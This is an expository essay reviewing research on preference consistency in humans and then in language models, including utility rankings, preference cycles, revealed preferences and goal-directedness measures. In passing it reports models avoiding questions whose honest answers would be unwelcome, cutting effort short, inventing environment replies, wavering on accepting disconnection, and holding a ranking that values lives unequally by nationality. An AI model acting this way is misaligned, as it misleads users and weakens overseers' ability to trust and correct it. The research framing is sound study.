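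A / (1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.2, £100 today is worth 100 and £110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the person takes the £100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth 100/7 = 14.3 and 110/7.2 = 15.3, and the person would rather wait. Thirty days later they will change their mind. Someone who discounted the future at a constant rate never would, because each day of waiting would reduce a reward's value by the same percentage. Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein brought pairs of rewards gradually closer in 1995, and 34 of their 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

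Most people know from experience that their goals can conflict. Someone sets an alarm for six to go running, then turns it off and goes back to sleep.

### How ordinary adults score

Laboratory gambles are good at finding faults but don't show how large the faults are in the population. The best evidence on that comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), a study of 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one of them, with equal probability. A point in one account might cost twice as much as a point in the other, and the prices changed from one choice to the next.

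The average score on Afriat's index was 0.881, so the typical participant chose like a consistent shopper who wastes about 12% of the money. Scores varied a good deal, since the figures that Choi and colleagues give for wealth imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.13. Older people scored 5.1 percentage points lower than younger ones, people on low incomes 3.3 points lower than those on high incomes, people with less education 2.6 points lower than those with more, and women 2.4 points lower than men. An earlier experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley gave an average of 0.954, even though it used 50 budgets and contradictions are harder to avoid with more budgets.

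Households also tended to be richer if the person who managed the money had a higher score. Among people with similar current incomes, education and family circumstances, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15% to 19% more wealth. Accounting for earlier years' incomes as well barely changed the result. Choi and colleagues conclude that the test measures an ability to make good decisions, and that this ability matters outside the laboratory. That seems plausible, though managing a lot of money might also make people more consistent.

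Since both accounts were equally likely to pay, nobody had a good reason to put more points in the more expensive one. Yet someone who always put everything in the first account would score 1.0, and 29 people almost always put everything in the same account. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and scored the combined list. A person who cares only about money should be just as happy with the mirror image, so if they chose sensibly, their score wouldn't fall, but the average score fell to 0.733.

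Choi and colleagues list several possible causes of the contradictions. People may slip with the mouse, miscalculate, use a simple rule to save effort, or want different things from one budget to the next. The index doesn't show which of these causes produced a contradiction.

### Why people's goals conflict

An agent can consistently want two things that it can't have together. A hungry animal near a predator wants both to eat and to be safe, and a single utility function can weigh these wants to determine what it does. Evolution explains why people have so many competing wants. Food, sex, status, safety and caring for children each helped our ancestors reproduce, and having a separate drive for each was enough to achieve this. This also explains why people still crave sugar where it is no longer scarce. But this account doesn't explain why anyone would prefer a to b, b to c and c to a,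 since a creature that weighed its drives consistently would usually have done better.

Tversky explained the cycles he found by saying that people save thought. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' IQs differ by more than three points, the employer takes the brighter one, and otherwise the more experienced one. Xavier has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Yasmin has 123 and four years, and Zoe has 126 and two years. The employer takes Xavier over Yasmin, Yasmin over Zoe and Zoe over Xavier. Each decision is reasonable, and comparing IQs is easier than judging each applicant overall. When Tversky explained a rule like this to a student who had just discovered a cycle in their own choices, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

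Recent evidence supports this account. Three experiments in *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) found cycles in people's preferences even with the test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but people were much more consistent when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole. The best program for a limited brain might well include such shortcuts. In Tversky's gambles they cost little, since even choosing a over e loses only 37 cents on average.

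The gap between choices and prices suggests that people sometimes have no settled preference until somebody asks for one. Naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, which is also in dollars, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that people's offers for goods such as wine and chocolate depended partly on the last digits of their own social security numbers, which the experimenters had first drawn to their attention. An irrelevant number shouldn't have affected the offers if people were recalling a stored value. But people don't invent all their preferences on the spot. Tversky's student chose d over e 20 times out of 20 over five weeks.

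Values that can't be compared would explain a different kind of failure. The owner of the Fabergé egg had no preference between it and the wedding album, and someone in that position may pick either if forced to choose. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that most experiments don't let people say they have no preference, and that choices near 50-50 easily form cycles by accident. Incomparable values could explain much wavering in the laboratory, and a good deal of agonising over careers and marriages, but not a cycle in which someone makes the same choice at least 15 times out of 20 at every step.

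The runner who turns off the alarm can be described as a single agent whose impatience depends on the delay, because the formula A / (1 + kD) produces the same reversals. The runner can also seem to have a long-term self that makes plans and a short-term self that wrecks them. This picture fits the way people act against their own future wishes, for example by putting the alarm clock on the other side of the room. Brain-imaging evidence is mixed. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues found regions that were especially active when one of the rewards on offer was immediate, which favours the idea of two selves. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reported that activity in much the same regions also followed the value of delayed rewards, which suggests a single system.

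The evidence for separate systems of habit and planning is stronger, and comes mainly from rats. A rat that has recently learned to press a lever for food will press less after the food has made it ill. After long training, it keeps pressing for food that it then refuses to eat. If researchers damage a part of the brain that supports habits, even a heavily trained rat presses less after the food has made it ill. So one animal can have a system that acts on what the animal wants now and another that repeats what used to work, and the two can conflict. People who drive to their old office by mistake on a Saturday are probably also acting from habit.

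According to *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), a feeling may override deliberation and make someone inconsistent, or it may just change what they want. The first would fit an account based on conflict between systems, and the second an account based on changing preferences. A frightened person who turns down every gamble is consistent for as long as the fear lasts.

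All of these accounts accept that the brain works out how much each option is worth, even if it does so badly or in several places. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned this in 2021. They argued that brain activity that rises with an option's value also tends to rise with other things, such as how much attention the option attracts, and that an animal can learn what to do directly, without calculating value at all. If they are right, a utility function may still summarise a person's choices, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows, but neuroscientists will not find one in the brain.

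### What people "really want"

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer can't work out a person's true goals from behaviour alone by allowing for the person's mistakes, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. This matters to AI researchers because a machine that learned what people want by watching them could then help them to get it.

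They divide a person into a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Many pairs fit the runner who sets the alarm and then sleeps through the morning:

- The runner wants to exercise, and the planner is weak-willed at six in the morning.
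- The runner wants to sleep, and the planner is too ambitious in the evening.
- The runner wants exactly this, to set an alarm and turn it off, and the planner is perfect.
- The runner wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the goal.
- The runner wants to avoid exercise, and the planner reliably works against its own goal, with the same weakness at six.

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. A machine that guesses the wrong reward function can do badly. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which its result falls short of the best by at least half the maximum possible shortfall.

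Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as Orseau and colleagues did when they compared agents with devices, doesn't help identify what a person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be used to compute their policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into "the person wants exactly this and plans perfectly" or "the person wants nothing and just does this". These empty explanations are therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

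Reversing the signs is even easier. If −p is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So "wants to win at chess and plays well" fits the same behaviour as "wants to lose at chess and always does the opposite of what it wants". The two descriptions are almost the same length, so we can't choose between them by simplicity alone.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones because it has to include how strong each bias is, for example why an irrelevant number affects people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it, and they concede that in some invented programming language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The point about reversed signs doesn't depend on this step.

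Measures of goal-directedness avoid the problem by restricting the planner in advance. Orseau and colleagues, for example, consider only planners that choose the best action apart from random errors. That works well for a triangle heading for a balloon, but human errors aren't random. An observer who treats them as random would conclude that the runner wants to sleep in and enjoys setting alarms for its own sake.

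Even so, people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. One might be that people don't aim at their own misery, and another that what someone says after calm reflection counts for more than what they do half asleep. With a few such assumptions, a machine might be able to learn the rest from data.

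When Slovic and Tversky presented the Allais choices in 1974, their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Culture and the order of the questions also affect such judgements. Studying the brain might narrow down what people's goals could be, but if Hayden and Niv are right, the brain may not store goals.

To say what humans really want, we need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and the facts about behaviour don't supply one. Some answers are still better than others. Nobody seriously thinks, for example, that chess champions are trying to lose. But in the cases where people most want an answer, such as whether to respect a person's plan in the evening or their conflicting wish the next morning, the answer depends mostly on which standard we choose.

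### Where this puts people on the scale

The average Dutch adult scores 0.88 on Afriat's index of consistency, lower than a program that picks options in alphabetical order. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right about most cycles, people are close to the ideal in a narrower sense, because their preferences at any one moment are nearly always transitive. They are further from it over several weeks, because no single utility function fits their preferences throughout that time unless it also takes changing circumstances into account. For example, the professor's choices are perfectly consistent once the observer considers where she is teaching. People are further still from the ideal when they choose between gambles, because many of them violate the independence axiom even after researchers allow for mistakes.

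How strongly preference cycles count against a person's agency depends on what causes them. If they come from sensible shortcuts, they are weak evidence, particularly when each cycle costs only a few cents. If they come from separate systems with different goals, the person is more like the company board than a single maximiser, and an observer has to decide whether to assess the whole person or each system. For example, an observer who takes the evening's plan as the runner's goal will record a failure every morning, while one who counts two agents will record that the first sets the alarm and the second gets its sleep.

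## Whether language models have consistent preferences that guide what they do

People contradict themselves in experiments but still get a good deal done, whereas a language model could give consistent answers about what it prefers without tending to act on them. A tester therefore has to check both whether one ranking fits the model's choices and whether that ranking predicts what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

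### A ranking of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which they would prefer, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so they could calculate the percentage of times a model chose each outcome in a pair.

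They then looked for one set of utilities that would reproduce these percentages. Their formula gives each outcome an average utility μ, and lets its utility on any one occasion vary around that average with a spread of σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a $10 note has 0, and both have a spread of 1. The fraction is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the model should choose the kayak about 76% of the time.

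These utilities predicted new choices more accurately for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Higher-scoring models also chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models Mazeika and colleagues checked, changed little when the questions came in other languages or in the middle of a software task.

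Some of this consistency is easy to achieve, since almost any system that understands the words will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact. A model could also produce a stable ranking by judging what people generally consider good, much as it could rank cities by size without caring about cities.

Mazeika and colleagues ran two further tests for signs of an expected-utility maximiser. One used gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. They worked out the gamble's utility from the model's choices, as they did for any other outcome, and compared it with the average of the utilities of $100 and $0. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election roughly matched the average utility of the individual candidates winning,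 weighted by the model's probabilities.

The fitting doesn't force these numbers to match, so their close match is real evidence. But a small average error doesn't show that a model satisfies the independence axiom, because someone who gives certainty a little extra weight, as many people do in the Allais choices, could also have one.

In the other test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over from choosing "A" or "B" to answering in free text, but the models were still only saying what they would do in imaginary situations.

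One result in *Utility Engineering* is evidence against models becoming more consistent as they become more capable. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, its choices closely followed hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to change their minds as rewards come closer. In more capable models, hyperbolic discounting fitted the choices better and discounting at a constant rate fitted them worse.

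### One noisy ranking or several?

If a model's contradictory choices are only noise around one ranking, its choices should follow a pattern called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. A ranks further above C than B does, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, when the first two percentages are both at least 50%, the third should be at least as high as the larger of the two.

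In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) checked this pattern in seven fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. The models compared 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 descriptions of people whom a runaway car might hit. The researchers simulated how many violations noise around a single ranking would produce, and found significantly more in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when they analysed each combination of wording and option order separately.

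In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

This test assumes that every item is equally noisy, so it rules out less than it seems to. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a spread of 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. The formula then predicts A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 74%, well short of the 92% the pattern requires. So a single ranking can still violate the pattern, but it can't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete, because under this formula the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time.

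Chawla and colleagues propose that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. For each answer, their mixture model first draws a ranking k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ the answer is then a coin toss, and otherwise it depends on the scores θ that this ranking gives the two options:

P(i over j) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

To see how this can produce the cycle, leave out the noise and suppose the model uses three rankings, each listing the people from most to least likely to be sacrificed:

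- Executive, old woman, athlete: 45% of the time.
- Old woman, athlete, executive: 45% of the time.
- Athlete, executive, old woman: 10% of the time.

The athlete comes before the executive 55% of the time, the executive comes before the old woman 55% of the time, and the old woman comes before the athlete 90% of the time. As with the company board's votes, the totals form a cycle even though each answer came from a consistent ranking.

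In most cases, the mixture did at least as well as a single ranking at predicting comparisons that the researchers had held back. Its advantage was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", formed from the conflicting views of the many people who wrote its training text and rated its answers.

That description suits the moral dilemmas better than the factual questions, which also produced several rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is not a conflict of values. A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain every contradiction. Noise around one ranking couldn't account for Gemma 4 31B's violations on the moral dilemmas, but fitting the mixture model still produced only one ranking. All seven language models are small,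 so the results are compatible with the claim that consistency grows with scale.

### Moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, each violating one of seven principles such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They showed each of the 21 possible pairs of principles in both orders, using six groups of examples that ranged from severe to mild, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so they didn't need to repeat any question.

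In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fit a complete ranking of the seven things being compared. Random choices would do so about once in 400 sets. But only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, showed a decisive ranking, in which the model chose the higher-ranked thing in every pair with a probability of at least 90%.

Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. This test uses the rule that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people, with further conditions because there are seven options. A model can pass even if its majority choices are cyclic, like those of the professor choosing between meeting places. It can also have a clear ranking and fail, for example if it always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time.

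This need not contradict Chawla and colleagues, who asked a different question. A mixture of rankings can predict choices better than a single ranking without fitting them exactly. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to answers pooled across four wordings and both orders, so some of their separate rankings may reflect responses to different versions of the question.

The order of the options had a large effect in the moral test. Reversing it changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of examples, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the original order and as the sixth worst with the reversed order. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off the models' reasoning to read the probabilities, so a model that reasons before answering might do better.

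### Putting prices on someone else's preferences

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave each model a description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. This tests whether a model can represent someone else's preferences consistently, not whether it has preferences of its own.

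The researchers asked for the same information in two ways and checked whether the answers agreed. Suppose a model says the person would pay at most $500 for a flight listed at $400, and at most $380 for one listed at $300. The person would gain $100 from the first flight and $80 from the second, so the price of the first would have to rise by $20 for the person to have no preference between them. The researchers also asked the model directly for this price increase.

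For each of the six models, no single set of dollar values could reproduce all the average answers. Depending on the model, in 42% to 88% of the comparisons between the two kinds of question, the answers disagreed by more than sampling error could explain, and in 2% to 13% of the comparisons the two methods clearly favoured different options. People show a similar reversal when they choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

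With the best-fitting dollar values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and flats, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest hotel error but failed the fewest statistical tests, probably because its answers varied more between attempts, which makes a lasting contradiction harder to prove. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so they can't say whether the models were less consistent than the people they stood in for.

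### How a test can create or hide consistency

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable moral ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But the averages didn't match any of the individual sets. A simplified example with three wrongs shows how this can happen:

| Judgement | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
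| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm is worse than betrayal | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Betrayal is worse than sacrilege | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Harm is worse than sacrilege | 30% | 90% | 60% |

The majority choices form a cycle in each order, but the averages give a tidy ranking of harm, betrayal and sacrilege.

Averaging over the two orders can also reveal an existing ranking. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. But it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models answer with a fixed letter when they are indifferent, and that averaging correctly turns this into a 50–50 choice. They also found that their utilities fit the choices better after averaging, but this is weak evidence, because averaging would improve the fit even if it were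 creating the consistency. The car example is more convincing, since the answers changed sensibly with the amount of money.

Even there, a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a gap like that of the Fabergé egg's owner. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders when the sum rose to $3,100, that would suggest a gap, but recording those answers as a 50–50 choice would hide it. The method therefore can't establish that the preferences are complete, though Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that they are.

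Refusals cause a similar problem. Suppose a model refuses to choose between the lives of two nationalities 90 times out of 100, and picks the first nationality in eight of the other ten. A researcher who discards the refusals will report an 80% preference for the first nationality, while one who counts each refusal as half a vote for each side will report 53%. Neither figure shows the most important fact, that the model usually won't choose. Chawla and colleagues discarded answers that didn't name an option, while other researchers have used half-votes, so the same behaviour could look different in two studies. Reporting the refusal rate separately would avoid this.

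A narrow set of options can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an investment within the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favoured it. When two options are nearly equal, such effects can decide which one the model picks.

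Models' choices also depend on the setting. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models chose the premium version of a product more than twice as often, on average, when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure than when it suggested buying for use. Calling the purchase a special treat had the largest effect, which is reasonable, since a treat serves a different purpose. But models also chose the premium version about a third more often when the money came from a gift card rather than a bank account. These effects would not have appeared in a test that used only one setting.

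### Do models work harder for rewards they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects its work. They first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes such as saving 1,000 people of a given religion, saving 60 giant pandas or enacting a particular policy. They then fitted utilities to some of the choices, using the same kind of formula as *Utility Engineering*, and these predicted 94% of the remaining choices. By that standard, the models had very consistent preferences.

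The researchers then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which couldn't see the promised outcome, judged which piece of work was better.

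The same method compared other changes to the prompt. The win rates leave out ties, and 50% means no effect.

| Prompt whose wins the researchers counted | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward the model ranks highly | Reward it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
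| Harmful outcome if the entry wins | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a model a reward it preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of its work. It produced no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a plea for effort helped in 25.

Entries written for a preferred reward won only 48.6% of the time against entries written with an ordinary prompt. The judges could recognise better work and the models could produce it, since entries written after a plea for effort easily beat those from the same ordinary prompt. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help.

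The rewards also probably weren't too similar to make a difference. The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of pairs with the largest difference in utility, but it didn't rise steadily with the difference. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval extends to 53.6% and the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 pairs.

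The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. Their work got worse when the promised outcomes were harmful, so they didn't ignore the outcomes entirely. But developers train models to resist harmful requests, and that training could lower the quality of the work whether or not a model expected the harm.

The plea for effort isn't a perfect comparison because, unlike a reward, it is an instruction. The plea led to longer texts with a wider vocabulary, which the judges tended to favour. This shows that the models could produce work the judges liked better, but not that anything motivated them the way a prize motivates a person.

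Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings don't reveal desires like those that drive animals, and that worrying preferences found this way aren't necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but the second needs more care, because a preference can affect which option a system picks without affecting how hard it works. A translator may work equally carefully for every client they accept but still turn others away. *Utility Engineering* calculated from GPT-4o's choices that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If an aid agency let a model with that ranking decide where to send medicine, the ranking could do harm even if it had no effect on the model's essays.

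### When the choice has consequences

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. A model might, for example, have to choose between sorting 20 words into alphabetical order and sorting 40. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

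The models also chose which of two questions to answer, and generally avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly every model most often chose questions that the researchers had designed to draw out the kind of text models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, though it might also be a preference for whatever text a model produces most readily. Under either interpretation, the preference predicts what the model will choose.

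Wang and colleagues tested choices that the models had to act on and found, as in *Utility Engineering*, that more capable models had fewer preference cycles and stronger preferences. Several models strongly favoured one position in the list, and the researchers removed this effect statistically before calculating the strength of each preference. They also cite concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues, who found only moderate consistency between what models say they prefer and what they choose.

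Stated preferences can be a poor guide to choices in games as well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict how they would play the last round of several games. The models had no later moves to plan for in that round, so poor planning couldn't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

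According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. These results and the choices in *AI Revealed Preferences* suggest that preferences guide some of what models do, mainly when a model has to select or refuse something.

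The firm's paper-buying agent selects suppliers, so the firm has some reason to check the agent's preferences. Models in *AI Revealed Preferences* favoured well-written questions, and an agent with a similar preference might favour suppliers who write good emails. The firm could test this by giving the agent several offers that differ only in the quality of their writing, then repeating the test with the offers in a different order. If the agent kept choosing the best-written offer, the firm could raise the price in that offer to see how much extra the agent would pay.

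## How steadily AI systems pursue the goals they are given

People who use a model mostly want to know whether it will keep working towards the goal they gave it. Its success rate is a poor guide to this, because success depends on ability as well as effort. The firm's agent might miss the cheapest paper because it can't work out what a complicated contract will cost, or because it stops after reading two contracts out of ten, even though it could work out the cost. The firm would pay the same in both cases. Maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't distinguish lack of ability from lack of effort either.

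### Effort relative to ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return − random return).

The return is the model's average score on a task. The random return is what it would score by choosing actions at random, and the best return is what it would score by making full use of its abilities.

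In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Say that random pairs of blocks give towers of 14 cm on average, the model's own towers average 16 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 17 cm. It scores (16 − 14)/(17 − 14) = 0.67. Another model might be so bad at measuring blocks that it could average only 15.5 cm at best. If it does average 15.5 cm, it scores 1, even though its towers are shorter. A score below 0 means that a model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means that the researchers have underestimated its abilities. (A rock has no score, because its random, actual and best returns are all the same and the ratio is 0/0.)

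Finding the best return is difficult because the model can't see how tall the blocks are. It can measure them any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder who misjudges every block by as much as the model did in this task, and who always picks the two that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is the model's best return.

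Three other tasks required different abilities. In one, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The last task included all of this as well as measuring.

Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, although none of these tasks used more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when it only had to report a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them.

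One reading per block isn't enough to tell reliably which of two blocks is taller. If one is 8 cm tall and the other is 8.5 cm, a builder who measures each once will get the order wrong about a third of the time. With 16 readings of each, this falls to about 4%.

A model's success at a task didn't always match its goal-directedness. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when told what to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to decide what to build, which lowered its goal-directedness score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on this combined task but still scored very well for goal-directedness, because it built as accurately as it did when it only had to build.

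The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the measure reflects a lasting trait of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement its return stayed well below its best.

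The method assumes that a model tries hard on the small tasks researchers use to estimate its abilities. If it doesn't, they will underestimate the best return it could achieve, and its score will be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to keep its work short, for example, it would have a reason to stop measuring early.

Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, though the same tasks would work on newer models.

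### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model that falls short may fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish the two by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between each result and the model's average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its results vary but are correct on average.

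Suppose the firm needs 100 reams of paper, and two agents each place two orders.

| | First agent | Second agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders | 90 and 94 | 98 and 100 |
| Average | 92 | 99 |
| Bias² | 64 | 1 |
| Variance | 4 | 1 |
| Error | 68 | 2 |
| Error-incoherence | 6% | 50% |

The second agent's average is closer to 100, its orders vary less, and its error is 97% smaller. But its error-incoherence is more than eight times as high, because it improves on the first agent much more in bias than in variance.

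The same thing can happen with multiple-choice questions. The Brier score, one of the error measures that Hägele and colleagues used, adds up the squared differences between a model's answer and the right one. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has a higher error-incoherence (0.9) than one that is right 60% of the time (0.6).

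Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mostly with at least 30 attempts per task. The tasks included science questions, software repairs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 changed its answer almost every time.

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that made a model reason for longer and on repairs that took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the others but had much higher error-incoherence.

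Longer thinking doesn't necessarily make errors more varied. A short argument might support only one plausible answer to a question, while longer arguments could support several. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may be partly a symptom of a model's uncertainty.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As they made the networks larger, bias shrank much faster than variance, which means the larger networks had learned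 where the lowest point was but still couldn't follow the path to it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduces the variance without changing the bias. The average of four independent orders from the second agent would have a variance of 0.25, so error-incoherence would drop from 50% to 0.25/1.25 = 20%. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell as expected when they averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers. A firm can only average orders it has not yet placed.

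### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The paper's title comes from an earlier suggestion by one of its authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), that more intelligent beings behave less coherently. This is almost the opposite of Omohundro's prediction that advanced AI will come to resemble the rational agents of economics.

The first evidence for this was a small survey. Four people drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 in all. Five other people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Nobody knew the hypothesis. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This was also true within living creatures, AI models and organisations separately.

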